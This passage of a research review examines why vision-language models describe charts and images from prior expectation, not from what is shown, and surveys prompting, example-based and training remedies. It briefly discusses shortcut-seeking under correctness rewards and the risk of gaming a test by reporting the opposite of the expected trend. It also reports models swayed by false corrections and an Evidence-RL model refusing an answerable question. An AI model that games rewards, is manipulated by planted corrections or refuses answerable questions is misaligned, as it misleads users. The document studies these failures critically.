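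GPT-5.2 also described only a third of the altered famous datasets correctly in Posit's test. It therefore gave up correct knowledge when a document falsely contradicted it, but kept to its expectations when the plot was accurate. The tests are too different to compare directly, but together they make it unlikely that the model generally favours memory over evidence. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a finding that even individual attention heads can switch from favouring the document to favouring memory when the conflict changes slightly.

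Models also don't reliably defer to the evidence they are given when they should. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to persuade a model about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem for facts that change, because the model's memory of them is most likely to be out of date. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) studies a related conflict, between an outdated text and a correction supplied alongside it. The model often repeated the outdated fact. It adopted the correction when the correction explicitly named the question, but it adopted false corrections almost as readily as true ones. Anyone who controls the wording of an update can therefore control the answer.

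*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a system that works much like the Bayesian calculation. It starts with a probability that the supplied text is right, weighs the text against the model's memory, and tells the user when the two conflict. When the text contained a wrong fact, the system built on a Qwen model scored 76 to 96 points higher than a plain reader of the same text. But the paper warns against using memory to correct a source that is newer and authoritative. For such a source, the starting probability should be at least 0.9, and the method is useful because it labels remembered statements as memory.

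If the question is what the user's data look like, a plot the model has just drawn from that data belongs in that last category. The model's memory of `mtcars` can't be more up to date than the plot about the table in the user's session. But the memory may well be the better source if the question is how cars behave.

### Stating the observation, the expectation and the conflict

The simplest way to stop a prior from overriding a plot would be to tell the model to ignore the labels and everything else it knows. Altman and Couch found that this instruction produced fairly accurate descriptions, but they rejected it for data-analysis agents because the ignored information can be essential to the analysis. For example, they say a model is more likely to read a plot accurately if the user mentions having modified the `diamonds` table. A model that ignored context couldn't use that information,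 and would have no reason to suspect an error when a familiar relationship was reversed.

Salamon and Rayhawk's advice and the labels in *Don't Pick a Winner* both suggest a different solution, keeping what the model observed separate from what it expected. For the altered diamonds, a model might write, "The points clearly fall from left to right, so heavier diamonds cost less in this table. Price normally rises with weight, so someone may have changed the price column." The user can then combine the observation with their own prior without counting the prior twice. The word "clearly" matters too, because the user needs some idea of how likely the model is to have misread the plot to decide how much to change their belief.

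Reports like this will include false alarms, but their number falls quickly as models get better at reading plots. At a 10% error rate, 99 of the 108 apparent reversals were mistakes. At 0.1%, the same 1,000 plots would produce about one false alarm and ten real reversals.

Until models are that reliable, someone has to check the cases where the prior and the plot conflict. Posit designed its assistant to run only a little code at a time, summarise what it found and suggest next steps, so that a data scientist can follow the analysis. The company adopted this approach because the models of 2025 tended to see what they expected, and has kept it because models still miss faint irregularities, and users can't question an irregularity the model never mentions.

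## Can prompts, examples or tools make reports faithful?

Having a data scientist check every step is expensive, so several teams have looked for cheaper safeguards that don't change the model's parameters. They have tried changing the instructions, adding solved examples and supplying extra views of the picture. Some of these methods help a lot, but none works for every model, and several require someone to know in advance what is odd about the picture.

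### Asking for a description first

The simplest remedy is to tell models to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge, but Couch reported that this made little difference. Asking models to double-check their counts of altered body parts had also barely helped. Altman and Couch then tried to make Claude Opus 4.5 write down what it saw before interpreting it. Their prompt asked for a private memo that described only the plot's visual elements, ignoring the axis labels, as if the model knew nothing about the data or the subject. The model could then interpret the plot using whatever knowledge it liked. In another trial, they combined the memo with up to 2,000 tokens of extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it replies.

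Neither version raised Opus 4.5's accuracy above about 10% on the altered famous datasets. Both helped on invented data with suggestive names, where the memo alone brought accuracy to 92% (36 of 39 replies, if Opus 4.5 made the usual three attempts at each item). Posit later described the improvement on these items as modest, but the size of the gain is unclear because Posit gave no exact starting score.

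The two kinds of data probably differ in how strong an expectation they create, and a written description may outweigh a mild expectation but not a very strong one. This explanation fits the trials in which a second copy of the model supplied the description or the developer prefilled the answer. Those trials also put the correct trend into words and failed on the famous datasets.

The memos may also have been wrong. Opus 4.5 wrote them with the table's name and its own plotting code still in the conversation, and an instruction to ignore labels doesn't remove either one. In at least one case the private note described the trend correctly and the reply contradicted it, but Altman and Couch don't say how many memos were accurate. That count would show whether the memos failed because they misdescribed the plots or because the replies didn't follow them.

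Asking a model to describe a chart first can make it perform worse. Lee and colleagues tried a describe-first prompt on charts with randomised data. It greatly improved GPT-5.5 and both Grok models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 80% to 73% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 68% to 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, already above 90%, hardly changed. Developers who add such a prompt need to test it on the model that will use it.

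### A fuller set of instructions

Bluffbench leaves out the lengthy instructions that a real data-analysis agent works under. Posit ran the intuitive items through its own product, Posit Assistant, and the added instructions did not seem to distract the models from the plot. Claude Opus 4.8 and two settings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with the Assistant's prompting than with the bare set-up, and Haiku 4.5 scored about the same with either. Posit also reports that its agent outscored another popular coding agent.

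Posit, which makes the Assistant, ran this comparison and tested only Claude models. It attributes the gain to some combination of factors in the prompting and hasn't published the code that assembles the prompts, although users can ask the agent to show its instructions. Without a trial that removes one instruction at a time, other developers can't tell which instructions to copy.

A general appeal for accuracy is probably not what makes a prompt effective. The instructions in bluffbench2, the harder successor test, include the phrase ["Prioritize correctness and clear communication"].

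### Telling the model which source to trust

Lee and colleagues also tested whether direct instructions could make models follow either the chart or their own knowledge when the two conflict. They gave all 15 models two new prompts on CVLAT, in which every chart contradicts a known fact. In the chart-first prompt, they told the model to treat the chart as true and ignore any inconsistency with what it knew. In the knowledge-first prompt, they told it to rely on established facts wherever the chart contradicted them.

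The table shows VFRI, CVLAT's index of which source a model favours, for eight of the models. The index runs from −1 (the facts) to +1 (the chart).

| Model | Knowledge-first prompt | Standard prompt | Chart-first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.497 | +0.669 | +0.910 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.687 | +0.325 | +0.711 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.839 | +0.892 | +0.920 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.537 | +0.247 | +0.185 |
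| Llama 4 Scout | −0.524 | −0.339 | +0.077 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.473 | −0.594 | −0.262 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.036 | −0.358 | +0.375 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.264 | −0.496 | +0.600 |

Lee and colleagues sort the models into four types. Six models, including Opus 4.7 and Flash-Lite, moved in whichever direction they were prompted, though Haiku 4.5's shifts were small enough to be noise. The two Grok models, the two Llama 4 models and Qwen3-VL-8B moved towards the chart when prompted to, but not detectably towards knowledge. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved only towards knowledge. The two larger Qwen models moved towards the chart under both prompts.

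Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no room to follow the chart more often, but GPT-5.5 had plenty. One item asked whether IBM's second-quarter revenue was larger than Facebook's. GPT-5.5 gave the chart's answer every time when the companies had neutral labels and 97% of the time with their real names, but only 29% of the time under the chart-first prompt. Lee and colleagues picked out this single item as an illustration, but it shows that telling a model to trust the chart can make it less likely to give the chart's answer, even when it can read the chart.

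Under the chart-first prompt, 12 of the 15 models moved significantly towards the chart. The instruction is useful but doesn't fully solve the problem, since both Grok models still favoured the facts.

Unexpectedly, Qwen3-VL-32B followed the chart more when the prompt told it to trust its knowledge. Its typical answer also grew from 7 tokens to 212, and the 235B model's from 3 to 136. On a chart of national economies, for example, the 32B model had answered only "(a)", but under the knowledge-first prompt it began by describing the chart and reading off values. Lee and colleagues propose that the instruction to check for contradictions made the model examine the chart more closely, and that the evidence it wrote down then influenced its answer, though they call this explanation only suggestive. The knowledge-first prompt also applies only if the model notices a contradiction, whereas the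 chart-first prompt always applies. In addition, the Qwen models knew fewer of the facts than most other models.

The wording of the prompts may explain the longer answers more simply. The standard prompt told models to "only reply with" the letter, and both new prompts left out "only". Qwen may have described the chart just because the new prompts allowed longer answers. If so, the fairest comparison is between the two new prompts, and there the instructions worked as intended. All 15 models, including both of the odd Qwen models, favoured the chart more under the chart-first prompt than under the knowledge-first one. A prompt that allowed long answers without naming a source to trust would show how much of Qwen's shift came from writing longer answers alone.

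### Showing the model solved examples

Examples have produced larger and better-understood gains than instructions, but so far only on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues tested in-context learning, which adds solved examples to the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If the task is to count the legs of a three-legged peacock, the prompt might first show a five-legged dog with the answer 5 and a two-legged parrot with the answer 2.

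The study has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. The main set contains 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones. An image generator made or redrew the ordinary pictures too, so that models couldn't tell the two kinds apart by style. Two people labelled every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept a picture only if both chose that answer. This check removed 426 of the 936 altered candidates.

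Models saw 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples, with ten different sets for each number above zero. Wang and colleagues balanced the sets so that each answer appeared about equally often, and mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones. A model therefore couldn't do well by copying the most common answer or by assuming that every picture had been altered.

With sixteen examples, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered pictures but only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32B model gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The gains listed for the 235B model's separate tasks average closer to 23 points, so the exact size of its improvement is uncertain, but either figure is much larger than its gain on ordinary pictures.

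Accuracy rose mainly on pictures where the usual answer was wrong, which is the main evidence that a prior had been overriding what the models could see. This is what should happen if the examples led the models to use an ability they already had. If the examples had merely taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture. A handful of examples should also have helped little if the models couldn't see the altered feature.

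The smaller room for improvement on ordinary pictures doesn't explain the difference. The 32B model started at 86.9% on them and didn't improve, though it could have gained 13 points. On the colour task, its accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% for altered animals, which removed nearly nine in ten errors, but fell from 91.7% to 87.9% for ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues also checked what it was about the examples that helped, by changing the sixteen that Qwen3-VL 32B saw before counting legs.

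| Examples before the leg-counting question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals with their leg counts | 54.4% |
| Abstract shapes with their counts | 43.5% |
| Animals with their colours | 34.6% |
| Leg counts with blank pictures | 28.4% |
| Traffic signs with their shapes | 25.2% |

The examples had to include pictures and show the right task. A longer prompt full of correctly formatted answers evidently wasn't enough. Examples of counting shapes gave about half the benefit of examples of counting legs, even though shapes create no expectation that the model could learn to override.

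Examples also helped when the question began with a reminder of the prior, such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs". The reminder lowered accuracy without examples from 33.0% to 28.9%. Sixteen examples raised it to 51.0%, close to the 53.7% they produced without the reminder. This is encouraging for charts, where axis labels provide a similar reminder, though Wang and colleagues didn't test any charts.

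Earlier work found that examples helped little on VLMBias, the test with five-legged animals and four-striped shoes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to using too few examples, with too little variety in their answers. With their own examples, models of roughly 30 billion parameters from five families gained between 9.7 points (Qwen3-VL) and 30.3 points (Qwen3.5) on ordinary and altered pictures combined. Letting models reason before answering gave no consistent further gain.

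### Where examples stop helping

The smaller 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL gained only a little, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures. In a separate check with simple shapes, Wang and colleagues shuffled the answers in 32 examples. The 235B model's accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, while the 2B model's stayed at about 63%, so the small model seems to have made almost no use of which answer went with which picture. Sixteen examples even cut Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on object direction from 64% to 22%, possibly because so many pictures make the prompt very long.

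In counting tasks, accuracy on ordinary animals fell with examples, by 7.0 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and 6.3 for the 235B model. A model that recalls that dogs have four legs is right without counting, but once examples lead it to count, it will sometimes miscount. On altered animals, accuracy rose from 4% to 36% for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 21% to 70% for Gemma 4 31B, so how many errors remain depends heavily on the model.

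The team tested counting without any prior expectation by using pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes. Examples gave no reliable improvement, and accuracy fell for some numbers of shapes. Examples appear to help a model choose an ability it already has, but not to improve a weak one. This suggests that examples might have corrected the 2025 models' reversed trends, since those models could read a trend under neutral labels. They would probably help much less with thirty faint points on a line.

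In the object direction task, every altered object faces up or down, and no ordinary one does. The 235B model's gain of 39.8 points may therefore come partly from seeing examples in which those rare answers were correct.

### Crops, enlargements and a second picture

Another approach is to make the evidence easier to see. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing What Is Actually There* with PriVE-Bench, a set of 1,469 altered images. Some show objects with a missing part, the wrong number of parts, a changed logo or an unusual colour. Others are brain scans in which the researchers replaced the tumour with the same region from a different type of scan. The prompts stated the usual fact before asking about the image, which makes the test harder than an ordinary question.

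Models received the altered image alone, alongside the original, or with help finding the relevant detail. A crop enlarged that detail, and a zoom panel added an enlarged view to the full image. The table gives accuracy on the altered image alone and the change in percentage points with each kind of help.

| Model | Altered image alone | With the original | With a crop | With a zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
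| GPT-5 | 46.7% | +7.8 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6% | +0.7 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.3% | +9.5 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 37.5% | +4.0 | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.5% | +11.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.7% | −8.0 | −7.2 | −5.2 |

Seeing the original helped seven of the eight models tested, especially when they could directly compare a visible feature such as a count or a colour. But when the altered image lacked a part, accuracy fell by 17.4 points on average, and only GPT-5 improved. Showing the normal object may have reminded the models of the part they had to report as missing.

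Enlarging the detail helped the two commercial models but lowered average accuracy for the six open ones. It worked best for altered everyday objects, where crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points across all models. Even the better of the two views lowered counting accuracy by 3.1 points. Giving the expected answer less often didn't always make a model more accurate. With crops, InternVL3.5-38B gave the expected answer slightly less often, but its unclear or off-target answers rose by 8.5 points and its accuracy fell.

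These results look worse than those from VLMBias, where cropping out the familiar surroundings raised accuracy by 21 points. The models and images differ, and so do the prompts. Cropping can remove the visual reminder of what is normal, but in PriVE-Bench the question still contained a written one. A chart agent faces a similar problem, because cropping the axis labels out of an image leaves the column names in the conversation.

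Sun and colleagues also chose each crop knowing where the alteration was. An agent that has to choose its own crops would probably gain less from them.

### When nobody suspects a conflict

An analyst who knows that a column is reversed can tell the model, which makes it more likely to read the plot correctly. Most people who need help don't know this, so they can't crop the right region, and they seldom have an unaltered original for comparison. An agent could fetch the true `mtcars` table, but a company's sales records have no published version to check against.

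Standing instructions avoid this difficulty because a developer can add them to every session. Of those tested on plots, the memo has the most specific evidence, and it suits the common case where the data is new but the column names are familiar. It also lets the model use its background knowledge after describing the plot, so the reply can still include a warning that something looks wrong. The chart-first prompt is riskier as a permanent setting because it includes an instruction to ignore inconsistencies, which the user may need to hear about.

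A developer could also include balanced examples in every session. Half of them can be ordinary cases, so they don't presuppose a conflict between the plot and the model's expectations. The developer would still have to anticipate what kinds of plot the agent will see, since examples from a different task helped little or did harm. Prompts could also get very long, because sixteen or more pictures can push one past 100,000 tokens.

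For altered famous datasets, changing the model has worked better than changing the prompt. Opus 4.5 stayed at around 10% with every intervention Posit tried, while Opus 4.8 exceeded 50% a few months later without any of them. Prompts therefore matter most to people using cheaper or older models, and those are also the models on which remedies most need testing.

To catch faint irregularities, a user can ask the agent to plot the raw points before adding a fitted line, since Posit found that models noticed far fewer faults once they had drawn one. The user can also ask for numerical checks, such as counting repeated values or comparing units between groups. bluffbench gives models only a plotting tool, so its scores don't show how often computing a correlation would have corrected their descriptions.

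## Can training make models faithful to what they observe?

Newer models do better on altered plots than older models did with any prompt, so developers have changed something in how they build or train them, but they haven't published what. Researchers have tested several ways of training smaller open models to rely on the picture. These methods reduce how often a model's expectations override what it sees in ordinary pictures, sometimes by a lot, but nobody appears to have shown that they work on charts that contradict a strong expectation.

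### When guessing pays as well as looking

After a model's initial large-scale training, developers refine it with examples, preferences or rewards, which is called post-training. Suppose they give the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer about a chart and 0 for a wrong one. The model can read the chart, or it can guess the expected answer from the chart's subject. The table shows the average reward for each strategy, assuming the model always knows the expected answer.

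| Charts that contradict the expectation | Always gives the expected answer | Reads 90% of charts correctly | Reads every chart correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If a model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and one chart in a hundred contradicts its expectation, perfect reading earns an average of only 0.01 more per question than guessing from expectation. A model that reads 90% of charts correctly earns less than one that guesses until more than 10% of charts contradict the expectation, so this reward can push a model away from the chart while it is still learning to read. Many real training questions ask for values that nobody could guess, and those do reward reading. But a model can learn to read for those questions and still guess whenever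 it has a strong expectation.

The usual training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), doesn't correct this. The model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. A correct answer read from the chart gets the same score as a correct guess, so training favours neither.

One way to test the argument is to check whether training a model without pictures still raises its scores on picture questions, and it does. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), models trained without visual information but tested with real images showed about half the usual improvement at 3 billion parameters and nearly four-fifths at 7 billion. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) reports similar gains on physics problems, and those gains shrank as the researchers deleted text from the training questions. The models had been learning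 from the wording, from patterns in the answers and from practice at reasoning.

A reward for correct answers can still teach a model to look at the image if it can't answer correctly any other way. In another experiment in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to find a target in a crowded scene, and its accuracy on even denser scenes rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey rectangles instead produced almost none of that gain. Keeping the same pictures and reward but adding a caption that contained the answer reduced the gain by nearly two-thirds. Familiar column names may have the same effect as the caption, because they let a model answer without learning to use the plotted points.

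One remedy is to train models on questions they can't answer without the picture. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) applied this to video and found that reinforcement learning on such questions could outperform more elaborate training methods. Other researchers have changed what the training rewards.

### Image-DPO: one answer, two pictures

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method and a test for it, ViLP. The test has 300 questions with three pictures each. One picture shows the answer anyone would guess from the question, and the other two show unlikely answers. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck might come with a picture of a long-necked elephant. In the main version, a sentence before each question hints at the usual answer. People identified 98% of the unlikely answers, and GPT-4o identified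 66%.

The training method adapts direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO normally gives a model a good and a bad answer to the same question and trains it to favour the good one, using an earlier copy of the model as a reference. Luo and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes tell the two answers apart from the text alone. Their version, Image-DPO, keeps the question and answer fixed and changes the picture. The good picture is intact, and the bad one is a copy that software has blurred, pixelated or edited to change its content. For each pair,

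loss = −log σ(α × [*r*(good) − *r*(bad)])

where *r*(picture) is the probability that the model now gives the answer with that picture, divided by the probability that the reference copy gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly differences count. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training makes the answer 1.2 times as likely with the good picture and 0.6 times as likely with the bad one, and α is 1, the loss falls to about 0.44. A model that ignores the picture can't lower the loss at all, because its two ratios are always equal.

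Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the unlikely answers from 29.7% to 34.2%, which is 27 more correct answers out of 600. Accuracy on the usual answers also rose, from 71.3% to 75.0%, so the model hadn't just learned to avoid them. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of data reached only 31.3% on the unlikely answers, and 31.0% when the researchers damaged the pictures in that data too. The benefit therefore came from comparing pictures, not just from seeing damaged ones.

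Luo and colleagues report a much larger gain for another model, Cambrian-8B, from 8.7% to 20.8%. But that model had failed to follow the instruction to answer in one word 62% of the time, so part of the gain may come from learning to follow the format.

The modest gains make sense because training on pairs with blurred pictures only teaches the model that an answer needs visible support. That should help keep it from describing missing images, but it doesn't teach the model what to say when a clear picture supports an answer other than the one it expects. Pairs with edited pictures come closer, but the loss only makes the old answer less likely and doesn't train the model to give the new one.

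### PAPO: rewarding dependence on the picture

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model that they had trained with GRPO and traced 67% of them to misreading the picture. Their method, PAPO, adds a term to GRPO's objective that grows when hiding part of the picture changes how likely the model's reply is. For each reply, they calculate

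*r* = P(reply | question, picture) ÷ P(reply | question, masked picture)

added term = γ × (*r* − log *r* − 1)

The masked picture typically has 60% of its patches blacked out at random, and γ is a small weight such as 0.01 or 0.02. If masking makes no difference, *r* is 1 and the term is zero. The bracket is about 0.31 if the reply is twice as likely with the full picture as with the masked one, and about 0.19 if it is half as likely. The term therefore rewards any change, including one in the wrong direction, so GRPO's usual reward for correct answers has to steer the model toward the right one.

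Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PAPO instead of plain GRPO raised its average score from 58.8% to 61.7%. On the tests that depended most on the picture, the average rose from 54.1% to 59.4%. The headline relative gain of 17.5% comes from a different comparison, in which the competing method's training had collapsed.

PAPO can collapse too. When Wang and colleagues doubled γ from 0.02 to 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.9% to 34.4%. A larger model that collapsed began inserting unrelated words into its reasoning. Evidently, a model's replies can depend heavily on the picture without describing it correctly. To prevent collapse, the full method also penalises randomness in the model's output, both with and without the mask.

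Scatterplots would pose two further problems. A cloud of points still shows its trend when most of the patches are missing, so a faithful description might receive almost no bonus. PAPO could also reward a model that writes "falls" because it has read "horsepower" on an axis, since the axis labels are part of the image and the model's answer depends on them.

### Evidence-RL: hiding the part that matters

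*Evidence-RL* (2026) asks a narrower question, whether a reply depends on the part of the picture that should support it. The researchers used photographs in which people had already drawn boxes around objects. For each reply, they hid the box around the relevant object, then hid three other regions of the same size, and compared the effects. They hid a region by replacing its image tokens with the average of neighbouring tokens. The drop in the reply's log-likelihood is

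*s*(region) = log P(reply | picture, question) − log P(reply | picture without region, question)

The evidence margin *m* compares the relevant region with the others, and a gate *g* turns it into a multiplier between 0 and 1:

*m* = tanh([*s*(relevant) − mean *s*(others)] ÷ [standard deviation of *s*(others) + ε])

*g* = ½ × (1 + tanh(*m* ÷ 0.20))

reward = correctness score × *g* + 0.10 × *m*

The function tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

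In the paper's example, a car has one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare. Two replies give the correct count of four, but one comes from looking at the wheels and the other from assuming two in front and two behind. The drops and the correctness score below are invented, but they reproduce the published gates and rewards.

| | Looked at the wheels | Assumed an ordinary car |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when the wheels are hidden | 0.60 | 0.37 |
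| Drops for the other regions | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Evidence margin *m* | tanh(1.00) = 0.76 | tanh(−0.15) = −0.15 |
| Gate *g* | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Reward, with a correctness score of 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

A reward for correctness alone would give both replies the same score. Here the reply that came from looking gets seven times the reward of the other, so GRPO can favour it.

However, the formula can rank a wrong reply above a correct guess. A wrong reply with a correctness score of zero and a margin of 0.76 would earn 0.08, almost as much as the correct guess. If the guess had a margin of −0.30, it would earn almost nothing and rank below the wrong reply. The paper describes correctness as the dominant influence, which may be true on average but isn't guaranteed for every group of replies.

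The margin is also a noisy measure. On counting questions, hiding the relevant box had a larger effect than hiding the other regions in 63% of cases, where chance would give 50%. On questions about whether an object was present, the figure was only 55%. Both figures fell below 50% on blank images, so the signal comes from the picture.

### What Evidence-RL improved

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and models trained from it. FREAK tests small visual details that often contradict expectations, such as glasses with one arm. VLMsAreBlind tests fine visual detail, and HallusionBench tests illusions and invented content. SophiaVL-R1 is a competing method that rewards good reasoning but doesn't check which part of the picture an answer depends on.

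| Test | Before | PAPO | SophiaVL-R1 | Evidence-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 12.18% | 12.80% | 24.18% | 26.40% |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.44% | 47.92% | 47.09% | 54.02% |
| HallusionBench | 68.64% | 69.50% | 66.87% | 70.08% |
| CountBench | 81.82% | 90.90% | 82.83% | 88.89% |
| Average of nine tests | 61.19% | 63.80% | 63.99% | 67.13% |

Of these benchmarks, FREAK comes closest to testing prior override. Evidence-RL more than doubled the model's score on it, although the model still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong. SophiaVL-R1 scored within about 2 points of Evidence-RL, so most of the gain doesn't require a reward for using the right region of the image. Evidence-RL hardly changed the score on HallusionBench, and PAPO did better than Evidence-RL at counting.

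These models were trained on different data, so *Evidence-RL* also compares training methods on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, with the same 15,314 examples and the same number of steps.

| Test | Before | Correctness reward only | Evidence-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.95% | 18.73% | 23.12% |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.44% | 72.90% | 73.10% |
| HallusionBench | 47.20% | 57.93% | 78.10% |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 66.21% | 36.00% | 75.67% |
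| Average of nine tests | 62.46% | 61.22% | 73.80% |

Rewarding correct answers alone produced two-thirds of the improvement on FREAK and nearly all of it on VLMsAreBlind. Much of Evidence-RL's average lead of 12.6 points comes from the damage that correctness-only training did on other tests. The model trained only for correctness fell 30 points on MMMU, which helps explain why that test alone accounts for over a third of the lead. The evidence reward seems to have protected the model's general abilities at least as much as it improved its visual perception.

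Qwen3.5-9B's starting scores are also surprisingly low. They were well below those of the older Qwen3-VL-8B on both FREAK and HallusionBench, so training may have partly restored abilities that the test set-up had not brought out. Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 2.3 points on FREAK, from 28.9% to 31.2%, and 1.3 points on average, so the method may help less with models that start out stronger.

In the matched comparison, PAPO's average fell to 41%, and the model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. PAPO is sensitive to its settings, so the poor result may be due more to that training run than to the method.

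### Training on counterfactual charts

Unlike these three methods, ChartCF, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning More from Less*, trains models specifically on charts. They started from 10,000 charts with known plotting code and had GPT-5 change only the detail that determined the answer to a question about each chart. If the question was "Which bar is higher?", for example, GPT-5 might shorten bar A so that the answer became B. They then kept the 4,000 pairs in which the original and altered charts looked least alike.

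ChartCF combines two preference losses. One makes "A" more likely relative to "B" when the model is given the original chart. The other, as in Image-DPO, makes "A" more likely with the original chart than with the altered one. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results after this training on CharXiv, the test built from scientific figures.

| Training | Accuracy on CharXiv |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
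| 4,000 ordinary examples | 65.9% |
| The same examples plus 4,000 altered versions | 65.1% |
| 300,000 ordinary examples | 67.4% |
| 4,000 pairs with both preference losses | 68.9% |

Adding the altered charts as ordinary training examples didn't help, but training that compared each one directly with its original did. Bao and colleagues left the image encoder and connector unchanged, so the whole improvement came from how the language model used the information it already received.

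The model learned almost nothing from very subtle changes. Training on the half of the 10,000 pairs with the most similar charts gave 61.8%, compared with 69.3% for the least similar half. The method should therefore work well for reversed trends, which are easy to see, but probably not for faint irregularities.

ChartCF's training pairs don't fully address priors, because the preferred answer always belongs to the original chart. If the original shows a familiar pattern and the altered version reverses it, the first loss rewards the expected answer, and the model is never trained to prefer the surprising one. Using each chart in turn as the original would fix this. Bao and colleagues tried a related loss with a symmetric term, and it scored slightly higher on CharXiv, at 69.3%.

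ChartCF's five tests all use ordinary chart questions, and GPT-5 didn't choose its changes to contradict expectations. No published study appears to have trained a model on counterfactual charts and then tested it on unseen plots of familiar subjects with the trend reversed, so it is unknown whether ChartCF would fix the `mtcars` error. Testing this would take little computing time, since the main training took about 40 minutes on eight graphics processors.

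### What the 2026 scores say about training

The rise in scores on Posit's altered datasets shows that the error isn't built into this kind of model, but we can't tell from the scores what caused the improvement. Developers may have trained on more charts, chosen training tasks that require looking at the image, improved the image encoder or strengthened reasoning in general.

More ordinary test scores from the companies wouldn't settle the question. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that accuracy alone can't show whether a model's vision, its reasoning, or the connection between the two has improved. But the models of 2025 could already read most plots with neutral labels, so better vision is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

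Because Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 are open models, researchers could give both the same conflict charts and compare their internal processing. They could also train Gemma 3 on balanced charts and see how much of the difference between the models disappears. If a few thousand examples closed the gap, that would show such training is enough to produce the difference, though Google may have done something else.

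### How training can overshoot

Training can make a model rely too much on the picture. When models are shown a recoloured picture and asked about objects in general, they already tend to answer from the picture, and rewarding dependence on the image could make this worse. *Evidence-RL* describes a question about the mass of a cement truck, with a blank image attached and the options 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons. The trained model said it couldn't determine the answer from the image. The paper defends this as intended, but the question doesn't require a picture, and a useful assistant would answer it and mention that the image was blank.

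The damage seems limited to questions with pictures. On eight tests without images, the trained Qwen3.5-9B lost only 0.27 points on average. PAPO's developers attached images of random noise to text questions, and their model did about as well as before or better. Training a model to look at images therefore doesn't always cause overcorrection, though particular rewards carry that risk.

Models can also learn to avoid the expected answer without relying more on the image. This happened with VQA-CP, a test in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, if "yes" is usually right in training, "no" is usually right in the test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that random guessing that favoured the rarer training answers got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right without using the images,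 more than any published method. The paper also tested an ordinary model with its top-ranked answer banned. The model's accuracy on these questions rose from 43% to 82%, but on held-out questions with the original balance of answers it fell from 79% to 44%.

A chart model could take the same shortcut. If every familiar dataset in its training has a reversed trend, it can earn full reward by reporting the opposite of what it expects. It would then score very well on a test made of altered datasets but misdescribe the real `mtcars`.

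Training a model to use the right part of a picture can raise its accuracy even when the model doesn't learn to use that part. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods that trained models to use the regions people consider important. These methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40% to between 48% and 49%, but training with random regions, or with regions people considered irrelevant, worked equally well. The training had raised VQA-CP accuracy by weakening the models' priors, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 3 points.

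Those models were much smaller and simpler than current ones, but the check still applies. *Evidence-RL* shows that random boxes cut the evidence margin from 0.27 to 0.02. That supports the measurement, but it doesn't show how a model trained with random boxes would perform. Training one would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right region.

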